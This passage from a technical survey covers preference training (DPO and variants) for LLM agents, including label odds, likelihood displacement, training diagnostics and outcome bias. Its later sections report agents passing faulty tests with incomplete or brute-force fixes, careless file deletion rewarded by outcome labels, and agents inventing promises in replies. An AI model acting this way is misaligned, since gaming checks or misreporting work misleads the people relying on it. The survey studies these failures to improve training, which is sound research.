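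For the successful actions at a point, DDO defines a target distribution. Let $w_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)$ be the reference model's probability for action $j$, rescaled so that the successful actions add up to 1. The target is

$$w(j) = \frac{w_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{k} w_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the target keeps the reference model's proportions, and with $\alpha = 0$, it gives all successful actions equal probability. DDO uses $\alpha = 0.5$, so if the reference model splits probability 80 to 20 between two successful actions, the target splits it 67 to 33.

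For two successful actions $u$ and $v$, the loss trains the model towards a specific margin instead of an ever larger one:

$$m^* = \log\frac{w(u)}{w(v)} - \log\frac{w_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)}{w_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}.$$

In the example, this is $\log 2 - \log 4 = -0.69$, so the more common action has to become less likely relative to the other. The loss is the cross-entropy between the preference probability implied by this margin, $\sigma(\beta m^*)$, and the model's own preference probability. It is lowest when the model's margin equals $m^*$, and if the margin passes $m^*$, the gradient moves it back. Pairs of a success and a failure still use the standard DPO loss.

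The tests used a 1.7-billion-parameter model on WebShop, BabyAI (moving around a grid and handling objects) and BabaIsAI (puzzles in which the agent can change the rules). They measured success and coverage, which is the number of different successful routes divided by the number of attempts. Averaged over the three benchmarks, DPO raised success from 66% after SFT to 68% but lowered coverage from 0.36 to 0.31, as expected from the argument about collapse. DDO raised success to 76% and coverage to 0.40. On WebShop, DDO's 10-point lead over DPO is five more purchases out of 50.

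Sampling DPO's answers at a higher temperature raised its coverage to 0.39, close to DDO's, but DPO still trailed DDO by 9 points on success. A test of recovery gives stronger evidence of the difference between them. The researchers took runs in which a model had solved a BabyAI task, replaced one of its actions with a different valid one and let the same model carry on. DDO still solved 75.2% of these tasks and DPO 69.7%.

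The study is also the clearest test of same-point pairs, because it varied the data and the loss separately. The alternative data came from independent runs at the same task, which the researchers compared at the first point where a successful run and a failed run diverged.

| Method | BabyAI | BabaIsAI |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82% | 90% |
| DPO, independent runs | 76% | 78% |
| DPO, deliberate forks | 84% | 94% |
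| DDO, independent runs | 87% | 83% |
| DDO, deliberate forks | 92% | 99% |

DPO left the model worse than SFT did when the pairs came from independent runs, but improved it slightly when they came from deliberate forks. One reason is that independent runs diverge early, so 79% of their pairs came from the first fifth of the run, when a choice often has little to do with the eventual result. More than half of the deliberate forks were in the second half of the run.

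Both DDO and *Davinci-Tool* need environments that can return exactly to an earlier state. A simulated shop allows this, but an agent that has sent an email or changed a live website can't go back and try the alternative. DDO's tests also don't include random environments.

### What the labels teach

A same-point label comes from how a run ended, so it depends on more than the quality of the action. Suppose that after action A, the run succeeds with probability $p$, and after action B, with probability $q$. If each action gets one independent continuation, A wins the pair when its run succeeds and B's fails, which has probability $p(1-q)$. B wins with probability $q(1-p)$. Developers drop the pairs with equal outcomes, so among those that remain, the odds that A is the chosen action are

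$$\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

For success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the odds are 4 divided by ¼, or 16 to 1. For 0.6 and 0.5, they are 1.5 to 1.

These odds fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with each action's score equal to the log of its odds of success, $r(x,y) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this score into the formula for the optimal model gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} \left[\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}\right]^{1/\beta}.$$

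At its optimum, DPO therefore raises the odds in the labels to the power $1/\beta$ and multiplies the reference model's preference by the result. The table shows this multiplier and, in the last column, the multiplier $e^{(p-q)/\beta}$ for the reinforcement learning objective from the first section with success as the reward.

| Success rates | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 0.1 | Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 |
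|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 16 | 256 | 1.1 trillion | 403 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 11 | 121 | 26 billion | 2.5 |

When $\beta$ is small, the optimal policy almost always chooses the better action, even if it is only slightly better. An agent choosing between routes that work 60% and 50% of the time loses little by using both, but at $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy favours the better one by 58 to 1. This is a second cause of the collapse that DDO is meant to prevent, and it occurs even when the data compare every pair of actions fairly. SelSkill and DDO both use $\beta = 0.1$, and TP-LLaMA uses 0.5. *Davinci-Tool* lists a "base preference scale" of 1.0, which is probably its $\beta$. Real training stops long before the optimum, so these multipliers show which way training pushes a model more than how the finished model behaves.

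The last column also shows that DPO on outcome pairs optimises a different objective from reinforcement learning on the same outcomes. Reinforcement learning depends on the difference in success rates, so 0.99 against 0.90 matters slightly less than 0.6 against 0.5. DPO depends on the odds of success, which are much better for an action that fails 1% of the time than for one that fails 10% of the time. This may suit tasks where rare failures are serious, but such pairs are scarce because only 11% of forks between those two actions end with different outcomes.

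The derivation assumes that the same decision appears many times in training, but a history usually has only one pair. *Davinci-Tool*'s 1,150 pairs come from 1,049 different histories, so most pairs have no opposing label to limit their margin. If the two actions' success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, 40% of pairs favour the worse action, and each of these affects training as strongly as a correct pair. If the actions are equally good, the label is random. The model can recover the true odds only by generalising from similar decisions in other tasks.

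Running several continuations from each action removes most ranking errors when the actions' success rates are far apart, but only a small share when they are close. For success rates of 80% and 20%, the better action ranks higher in 94% of pairs with one continuation each, and in over 99% with five each. For success rates of 60% and 50%, the share rises only from 60% to 66%.

Greedy continuation removes random sampling, so in a deterministic environment the same action always leads to the same result. The label is correct for that one continuation, but the continuation may not be typical. If the agent makes a good decision and its greedy continuation then fails because of a badly formatted date, the good decision becomes the rejected one. Repeating the run doesn't help, because it will fail on the same date.

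The success rates $p$ and $q$ also depend on which model finishes the run. Suppose a strong model completes an ambitious plan 90% of the time and a simple plan 70% of the time, while a small model completes them 30% and 60% of the time. The odds favour the ambitious plan by 3.9 to 1 if the strong model finishes the runs, but favour the simple plan by 3.5 to 1 if the small model does. Training the small model on labels from the strong model's runs would teach it to start plans that it usually can't finish.

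DDO takes this risk, because its expert has 122 billion parameters and the model in training has 1.7 billion. Replacing the expert with a 35-billion-parameter model lowered success on BabyAI from 92% to 87%. But the expert proposes the alternative actions as well as finishing the attempts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger finisher. TP-LLaMA's labels come from a search that could backtrack after a bad call. These labels suit TP-LLaMA because it uses the same kind of search when it runs, but an agent that gets only one attempt would need different ones.

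*Davinci-Tool* has the model finish its own runs, which makes the labels accurate for the model as it was before DPO. The labels can undervalue an action that leads to success only with skills the model hasn't yet learned, and they go out of date as training changes the model. Collecting new forks after each training round keeps the labels current. SelSkill does this, and its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 82.8% to 85.9% and then 86.7% over three rounds. A fourth round lowered it to 85.2%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting as usable pairs became scarce.

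## Running the training and detecting failure

In June 2026, Tang published an unusually complete account of one training project, including the settings that damaged the model. This is the study from the first section that used only 161 pairs. The agent, a small open model called Qwen3.5-9B, worked on the 375 customer-service tasks in τ²-bench: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, 114 for a telecoms company and 97 for a bank.

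### One project from start to finish

Tang first improved the agent without training it. A program links two tools if they share a parameter, such as a reservation number, and weights each link by how often the second tool followed the first in 532 successful runs. The resulting graph supplies a planning prompt (identify the customer, gather information, then act) and helps score up to three candidate actions at each step. This guidance raised average reward from 0.304 to 0.338.

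The program next finds where successful and failed runs diverge. In each failed run, it marks a suspicious step, such as a repeated lookup or a tool error. It then searches the successful runs at the same task for a step with the same customer or booking, the same pending goal and at least 40% overlap in the information gathered so far. If the two runs took different actions there, the successful run's action becomes the chosen one and the failed run's action the rejected one. If no step matches, the program compares the sender and first 50 characters of each message in the two transcripts, in order, and uses the first point where they differ.

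This procedure works on old logs and needs no saved states, but the pairs from the first method are only approximately same-point pairs. The prompt is the successful run's history, while the rejected action was a response to a different history. For example, the rejected action might ask for a reservation number that the customer in the successful run has already given. Nobody tried the rejected action from the prompt it is paired with, so its failure there is an assumption.

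τ²-bench also has annotations of which actions are correct. Tang used them to discard a pair if the successful run had already made a mistake before the divergence, or if the rejected action was in fact correct. This removed 26% of candidate pairs for the airline, 57% for the shop, 14% for telecoms and 12% for banking.

The shop figure is strong evidence that outcomes alone are a poor guide to where a run went wrong. A correct action on the rejected side is more harmful than a mistake earlier in the history, because training then discourages the correct action, while a pair with an earlier mistake may still show the right thing to do next. Tang doesn't say how common each fault was or give a separate result for unfiltered pairs, so their effect on the trained model is unknown. The annotations may also mark a valid alternative route as wrong. But most real tasks have no such annotations, and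 a developer with only outcome labels would train on all of these pairs.

DPO brought a further gain, to 0.355, nearly all of it from the airline (0.667 to 0.713) and the shop (0.289 to 0.319). In those two domains, average reward rose on 40 tasks and fell on 25. If DPO had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

Even this modest result is probably too favourable. Tang took the pairs from the test tasks and picked the final model from 16 training configurations partly because it had the highest reward on those same tasks. The unguided baseline is a single run, while the guided versions are averages of three. The study therefore shows that an agent can get slightly better at tasks it has already practised, but it did not test new tasks.

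DPO didn't help on the telecoms tasks. In about half of those runs, the agent looked up one phone line after another until it reached the 50-step limit, without making a change. When it did act, its actions were correct about 95% of the time. Preference pairs taken from the points where trajectories diverged gave it little direct guidance on when to stop searching, and Tang suggests SFT on examples of the switch from searching to acting instead.

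### A falling loss and a worse model

The worked example in the first section showed that the DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, if the rejected response's probability falls faster. This happened in two of the three configurations that Tang describes in detail.

| | Deployed | Overfitted | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
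| Training steps | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Chosen log-ratio | +0.03 | −0.28 | −1.16 |
| Rejected log-ratio | −2.80 | −4.21 | −6.21 |
| Margin | 2.83 | 3.93 | 5.05 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| Loss at that margin | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Tang's margins are differences between log-ratios, without the factor β. The rejected log-ratios and the losses follow from the other rows. In the worst configuration, the model gave the chosen response only about 31% of its original probability ($e^{-1.16}$) and could no longer do airline and shop tasks it had previously handled. Yet it had the largest margin, ranked the most pairs correctly, and had a lower loss than the deployed model, so a developer who watched only those three numbers would have picked it over the deployed model.

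The overfitted configuration differs from the deployed one only in that it trained for 50 more steps. Its banking reward fell to 0.01, but banking was so hard for this model that the drop amounts to only about six tasks. Across all 16 configurations, Tang found that a positive chosen log-ratio was the most useful sign of a healthy model.

A negative value isn't always a fault, however. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the log-ratio can never be positive:

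$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[h_\theta(x,y)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big] \le 0.$$

Some decline in the probability of the chosen responses is therefore normal if SFT has already taught the reference model to imitate them, as in ETO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) notes that later theoretical work by Rafailov and colleagues predicted a decline. Tang's chosen actions were the agent's own successes, and the model had not been trained on them with SFT beforehand, so their probability had more room to rise.

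### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", but they call it catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as a one-word answer, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely.

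This happens because a language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and a vector summarising the text so far. A DPO step on two one-token answers moves the summary vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises the score of every token whose vector points in that direction, including tokens that appear in neither answer.

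Suppose the token vectors lie on a single line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The direction from "Never" to "No" is +0.5, which points towards "Yes". If the model starts with 80% on "No" and 10% on each of the others, a step of size 2 changes their scores by −1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The new probabilities are 50% for "No", 4% for "Never" and 46% for "Yes". The loss has fallen because "No" has gone from 8 to 13 times as likely as "Never", but the model now outputs "Yes" almost half the time.

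For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity inside the model. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums of the model's summary vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, their score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^-\rangle - \|S^+\|^2.$$

A higher score means that the chosen and rejected responses are more similar and that training tends more strongly to make the chosen one less likely. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented this drop more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

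A related problem, the squeezing effect, comes from pushing down responses that are already unlikely. Most of the freed probability goes to whatever output was already most likely, according to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which also links the effect to repetitive output. Displacement is also common in ordinary data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked ten chosen summaries from a standard dataset during DPO, and all ten became steadily less likely.

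Agent pairs seem particularly prone to displacement. In a same-point pair, the shared history is part of the prompt and does no harm, but the two actions are often nearly identical, such as two cancellation calls with different booking numbers. Training the model to prefer one number to another could raise the probability of a third. This complicates the earlier case for using near-successes as rejected runs, since their similarity to the chosen run makes displacement more likely.

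### Evidence from reasoning and tool use

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, tested DPO on pairs of very similar solutions. They collected Qwen3-8B's wrong solutions to mathematics problems and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct only the faulty steps. This gave about 4,000 pairs in which the two solutions shared most of their text. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on an instruction-following test.

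| Training | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 83.0 |
| SFT on corrected solutions | 50.5 | 80.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 84.7 |
| Binary loss | 51.5 | 85.8 |
| Binary loss, moving threshold | 52.1 | 84.8 |

DPO preserved the model's other abilities but taught it almost no mathematics. Late in training, the chosen solutions stopped gaining probability while the rejected ones fell sharply. The binary loss replaces the comparison with two separate demands:

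$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(x,y^+)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta h_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

The first term falls only if the chosen response becomes more likely, so the model can't reduce it just by making the rejected response less likely. The version with a moving threshold subtracts a running average of the implicit rewards, which keeps the first term from fading too early. KTO, covered earlier, separates successes from failures in a similar way. DPO did improve the same model's play at Connect4, from 10.9 to 31.8, so DPO's failure here is specific to the mathematics training.

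*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic failure in an agent that answers questions with a Wikipedia search tool. The paper's method, AKBE, is meant to stop needless searches. During online reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each question with and without the tool, and an extra loss term trains it to imitate an efficient correct run. The paper tests two forms of this term, plain imitation (cross-entropy) and DPO with an incorrect or inefficient run as the rejected response.

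The DPO version did better than reinforcement learning alone between steps 80 and 140 but collapsed after step 150, while the imitation version kept improving. According to Chen and colleagues, the DPO version collapsed because both runs in a pair contain reasoning and tool calls, so lowering the probability of the rejected run gradually suppressed tool use altogether.

They didn't test this explanation separately. Another possible explanation is that they always picked the run with the most tool calls as the rejected one, so training on those pairs could have taught the agent to search less. Under either explanation, the pairs were fresh at every step, so up-to-date data doesn't prevent this kind of failure. A developer who had stopped training at step 140 would also have reported a success.

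### Keeping the chosen response likely

The most common remedy adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, so that training also rewards the chosen response directly. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, such a term largely prevented the decline. Chen and Yuille, who paired an expert's action with the model's likely mistake, found it essential. On a tool-use test, their 2-billion-parameter model scored 83.4% after SFT. Preference training then raised the score to 90.9% with the SFT term but lowered it to 72.5% without the term.

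With the paper's settings, its formula for the start of training gives the SFT term a weight of 0.5, which is 125 times the preference term's weight of $\beta/2 = 0.004$. A method called DPO can therefore be mostly imitation, at least at first.

Other remedies change the loss. IPO, for example, uses a squared error that targets a fixed margin, so exceeding that margin doesn't reduce the loss. But Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too, because even a modest margin can come from lowering the probabilities of both responses.

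### Choosing the settings

With a larger β, a pair's influence on training fades sooner. The factor that scales the pair's gradient starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.1 when the gap between the log-ratios reaches about $2.2/\beta$, which is 2.2 at β = 1, 11 at β = 0.2 and 44 at β = 0.05. A large β suits small or noisy datasets, where the model should stay close to the reference, while a small β makes sense when the labels are reliable and the model needs to change a lot.

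In practice, β alone doesn't stop training in time, so the number of steps and the learning rate have to limit it. Tang's worst model had a gap of 5.05 at β = 0.15, where the factor is still 0.32, so the loss still had nearly two thirds of its initial strength after the model had been damaged. At eight pairs per step, Tang's 100 steps went through the 161 pairs about five times, and 150 steps about seven and a half times. *Davinci-Tool* made only one pass.

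It is therefore worth saving checkpoints often and plotting the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately. The final choice of checkpoint should depend on how the agent performs in complete runs on tasks that supplied no preference pairs, including kinds of task it could already do before training. Counting tool calls and invalid actions would help catch a collapse like the one in AKBE.

Developers also have to decide how often to replace old runs with fresh ones. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied this frequency while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. The table shows accuracy on three tests.

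| Training | New answers | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Ordinary DPO captured only about half of the available improvement. Refreshing the answers every 100 steps captured the rest, and refreshing more often gave no clear further benefit. These results are for single answers. Agent runs take much longer to collect, which makes occasional refreshing more attractive. Old runs remain the only option when the environment no longer exists or the runs come from real customers.

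Developers who refresh the data must also decide whether to refresh the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues used both approaches. A fixed reference limits the total distance from the starting model, which protects existing abilities. An updated one lets the model keep moving over many rounds, but every log-ratio returns to zero at each update. If the log-ratio of the chosen responses falls by 0.3 in each of four rounds, the logged value never drops below −0.3, although the total fall is 1.2, about the same as in Tang's worst model. Developers who update the reference should keep the original model and measure log-ratios against it too.

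Finally, the prompt should be the same in training and in use. In an early version, Tang trained on pairs without the planning prompt and then ran the agent with it, and the average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. The later version included the prompt in every pair. Tang changed other parts of the system at the same time, so the mismatch may not explain the whole drop, but matching the prompts takes no extra effort.

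### DPO or online reinforcement learning

Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage of online reinforcement learning over ordinary DPO comes mostly from fresh data rather than the loss. When both methods learned from fresh answers, they performed about equally well.

For agents, the evidence is more mixed. On the shop tasks of τ-bench, Chen and Yuille's method scored about 3 points higher than GRPO with smaller models and roughly matched it with a 9-billion-parameter model. ETO, which applies DPO to whole trajectories, scored lower than GRPO at every size. But Chen and Yuille's method, unlike GRPO, depends on good expert runs. On their other tool-use test, GRPO often learned nothing from a task because all four of its attempts had the same outcome. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared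 DPO and GRPO for training a model that writes plans for another agent, and DPO scored 0.21 to GRPO's 0.18. Both this difference and the 3-point one on τ-bench are small.

*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest argument for staying offline. OffSeeker is an 8-billion-parameter agent that researches difficult questions on the web. It was trained with SFT on 33,000 runs and then with DPO on about 21,000 whole-trajectory pairs. A language model scored each run for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality, so the labels are not purely outcome labels. Each of the two best runs at a task was paired with each of the two worst, giving four pairs per task. Training on these pairs therefore rewards research that the judge scores highly, along with any biases in its scoring.

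The table shows Zhou and colleagues' figures for how much the second training stage added to SFT in OffSeeker and in two agents that used online reinforcement learning. GAIA contains general assistant tasks, and BrowseComp, which also has a Chinese version, contains questions whose answers are hard to find.

| Agent | Second stage | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, 8B | DPO | 47.6 → 51.5 | 24.2 → 26.6 | 10.6 → 12.8 |
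| DeepDive, 9B | Online RL | – | 15.7 → 15.1 | 5.6 → 6.3 |
| WebSailor-v2, 30B | Online RL | 66.0 → 74.1 | 28.3 → 44.1 | 24.4 → 35.3 |

DPO improved OffSeeker on all six benchmarks in the study, by 1.0 to 3.9 points, which supports the claim that a good research agent doesn't need online reinforcement learning. But online training can still add a lot, as it did for WebSailor-v2, which gained up to 16 points. WebExplorer, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained online, beat OffSeeker on three of the six benchmarks and lost on the other three. The three agents differ in size, data and starting ability, so their scores don't show which method is better.

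Zhou and colleagues also argue for offline training on grounds of cost. In their trial, 50 steps of GRPO used about $350 of web searches, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs. They put the search cost of offline training at zero, but this leaves out the searches the agent makes while the pairs are being collected. At four pairs per task, 21,000 pairs require at least 5,250 tasks with four runs each. Using their estimates of 15 searches per run and $1 per thousand searches, that comes to about $315. Offline training saves money because developers pay for these runs once and can reuse them for every later experiment. It also doesn't depend on a live search service during training.

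DPO is the better choice when runs are slow, expensive or impossible to repeat, when useful logs already exist, or when the aim is to correct a few recurring decisions. It also suits developers who can't afford the infrastructure for online training. Online reinforcement learning is better when the environment is cheap to rerun, the outcome check is reliable and the agent needs to learn from situations that arise only from its own new behaviour. DPO with periodically refreshed runs is a middle option, and on Lanchantin and colleagues' evidence it is a sensible default when the budget allows some new runs.

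The methods can also be used in sequence. Lin and Han trained Qwen3-8B with their binary loss and then with GRPO. The average score on three mathematics tests was 42.3 with the binary loss alone, 47.5 with GRPO alone and 54.7 with both. GRPO alone lowered the Connect4 score from 10.9 to 7.7, while the combination raised it to 29.4.

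## What success and failure reveal about judgement

Training that avoids every fault in the previous section can still teach the wrong lesson, because an outcome label only records how a run ended. Good judgement means choosing well given what the agent could have known at the time, including when to ask, check, stop or decline.

### Decisions and results

People also confuse a good result with a good decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of decisions made under uncertainty, such as a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students knew everything relevant that the physician had known, yet they rated the physician's thinking as better when the patient survived, an effect Baron and Hershey called outcome bias. Students who were asked said that the outcome shouldn't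 count.

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company server and finds a large folder of old project files. It can confirm that a backup exists before deleting the folder, or delete it without checking.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | The agent confirms the backup and deletes the folder. Nobody needs the files again. | The agent confirms the backup and deletes the folder. Somebody needs the files, and the backup turns out to be damaged. |
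| **Poor decision** | The agent deletes the folder without looking for a backup. Nobody needs the files again. | The agent deletes the folder without looking for a backup. Somebody needs the files, and they are gone. |

Outcome labels distinguish the columns of this table but not the rows. If a preference pair ranks the careless agent's lucky success above the careful agent's unlucky failure, DPO makes deleting without a backup more likely. The chance term in the section on whole trajectories describes the same problem mathematically.

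Over many runs, though, results are good evidence about decisions. Suppose somebody needs the files 5% of the time and 2% of backups are damaged. Careless deletion then succeeds 95% of the time and careful deletion 99.9% of the time. If developers pair one run of each kind, the results differ in only about 5% of pairs, but the careful run is chosen in 98% of those. With enough data, the labels therefore favour looking for a backup.

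That conclusion depends on when the outcome is checked. If the check runs as soon as the agent finishes, nobody has missed the files yet, so careless deletion always counts as a success. If looking for the backup also makes one careful run in fifty hit a step limit and fail, every usable pair favours carelessness.

### What the labels can teach

Outcome labels provide information about individual actions only if successful runs contain better actions than failed ones. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly, using 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks. The tasks came from HotpotQA (questions that need several facts), GAIA (general assistant tasks), BFCL (function calling) and τ²-bench (customer service). Two people independently labelled each of the 8,509 agent steps as correct, neutral or wrong, and agreed on 89.1% of them.

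| | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps in successful runs | 82.3% | 80.9% | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| Correct steps in failed runs | 25.5% | 27.1% | 64.3% | 47.3% |
| Wrong steps in successful runs | 14.0% | 12.4% | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| Wrong steps in failed runs | 64.6% | 62.6% | 31.9% | 48.0% |

Success is therefore a useful but rough guide to step quality. On τ²-bench, an average successful run contains about one wrong step, and an average failed run contains about seven correct ones. Training on a whole-trajectory pair of two such runs rewards the wrong step and penalises the seven correct ones, except any that the runs share at the start.

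The true share of sensible steps in failed runs may be higher than the labels suggest. Under the labelling rules, once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects it. An agent that books the wrong flight and then competently arranges a seat on it gets no credit for the seat. The annotators could also consult official solutions on the harder tasks, so hindsight may have affected their labels.

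With enough varied runs, outcome labels can teach an agent which actions tend to succeed in a given situation and how to recover from errors. Successful runs that contain wrong steps often show the agent getting past them, and a pair of runs that start from the same point, just after a mistake, can isolate the action that repaired it.

An agent can learn from outcome labels when to stop searching if endless searching leads to failure. Failed runs on GAIA averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0, although harder tasks probably account for part of that difference. But if an agent finds the answer and then makes ten more pointless searches, the run still counts as a success, so the agent doesn't learn from the label to stop earlier.

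The labels can also show when a tool is worth using. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models a Python interpreter for school mathematics problems. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 12% to 63% on problems it usually got wrong without the tool, but fell from 98% to 86% on those it usually got right without it. Part of both changes may be regression to the mean, since the researchers appear to have sorted the problems using the same attempts they used as the baseline. Still, preference pairs from both kinds of problem would favour the tool where it helps and count against it where it causes errors.

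### Successful runs with poor work

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often coding agents succeed through poor work. Eight models produced 1,815 runs on 47 real software bugs, and 1,136 of those runs passed the tests. A program labelled each action as exploring, editing, testing or bookkeeping. For each run, it merged other successful runs at the same task into a branching map of known solutions. It then scored the run on how much of the map its actions covered and how sensibly they were ordered, and deducted points for needless backtracking and repeated attempts.

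By this measure, 20.2% of the passing runs were ideal, 69.1% were solid but imperfect and 10.7% were lucky passes. Lucky passes ranged from 0.5% of successes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77.3% of its tasks, but 18.7% of those successes were lucky.

The 122 lucky passes fall into five groups.

| Type | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent tried one thing after another until something passed |
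| Incomplete fix | 41 | The agent fixed part of the problem, and the tests missed the rest |
| Unverified fix | 19 | The agent made a quick change and never tested it |
| Unusual but valid | 15 | The agent found a different solution that works |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent wandered for a long time before solving the task |

The incomplete fixes passed mostly because the outcome check was faulty, and better tests would catch them. The brute-force and wandering runs wasted effort but may have produced good patches, and the unusual solutions aren't poor work. Only the 19 unverified fixes, 1.7% of all successes, closely resemble deleting files without a backup. The headline figure of 10.7% therefore overstates how often these agents succeeded despite a reckless decision, at least on bugs that an agent can fix and test in a sandbox.

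*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared process and outcome across a wider range of work. The study ran 21 models on 320 tasks in areas such as finance, law, travel and retail, using simulated services. One grader scored the result, and another, Claude Opus 4.8, scored every turn on whether the agent pursued the right goal, worked efficiently, used the information it had and verified its results.

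Process scores and success had a correlation of 0.466, so differences in success account for about a fifth of the variation in process scores. The average process score of successful runs was 0.945 standard deviations above that of failed runs. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen success has a better process score than a randomly chosen failure about 75% of the time. Training on such pairs would therefore favour the run with the worse process score in about a quarter of them. This proportion might differ for pairs from the same task.

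In a sample of 100 successful and 100 failed runs, verification showed the smallest gap between the two groups. This fits the backup example, because a check that finds nothing wrong doesn't change the result. An agent that verifies ten correct bookings gets the same labels as one that verifies none of them. Checking improves the label only when there is a mistake to find and the agent goes on to fix it.

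Wu and colleagues also tested whether the quality of successful runs matters for training. They fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 5,000 successful runs, chosen either at random or for their high process scores. Choosing runs with high process scores raised the average task score by 0.08 to 0.09 more than choosing at random, on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.410 versus 0.326 for the smallest model). The experiment used SFT rather than DPO, but it suggests that labelling all successes alike discards useful information.

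### Faults that leave the result unchanged

Some faults do not affect the result. In Mohammadi (2026), *trajectory-judge*, a scripted agent handles refund requests at a simulated support desk. The script follows the procedure perfectly, so inserting a single fault produces a run whose error is known exactly. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones. In one type of fault, the agent issues a refund without first confirming that the customer is eligible.

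In 175 of the faulty runs, the case still ended with the right refund or referral to a human. An outcome check would label all 175 as successes, so training on outcome labels would not discourage these faults.

A language-model judge can't detect these faults either unless it sees the relevant steps. Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the customer's request and this reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four types of fault, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean versions of the same runs just as often.

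When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. But it caught only 9 of 50 faults in which the agent followed the procedure but added an invented promise to its reply, such as claiming to have cancelled a subscription that didn't exist. Real failures were also harder to detect than inserted ones. When a language model replaced the script for 60 runs, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and the step-checking judge caught 6 of them.

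An outcome label also can't show whether an agent acted for the right reason. Suppose every basic economy ticket in the training tasks is cheap and every other ticket is expensive. An agent that refuses to change basic economy tickets and one that refuses to change cheap tickets will behave identically and earn the same labels. If a customer later arrives with a discounted standard ticket, the second agent will wrongly refuse to change it. Reading the agent's written reasoning may help, but DPO makes all the reasoning in a chosen run more probable, whether or not it led to the right action.

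### Harm too rare to appear

Even a check that detects every kind of harm can't label a disaster that never happened during data collection. If an action causes serious harm with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it, developers need

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

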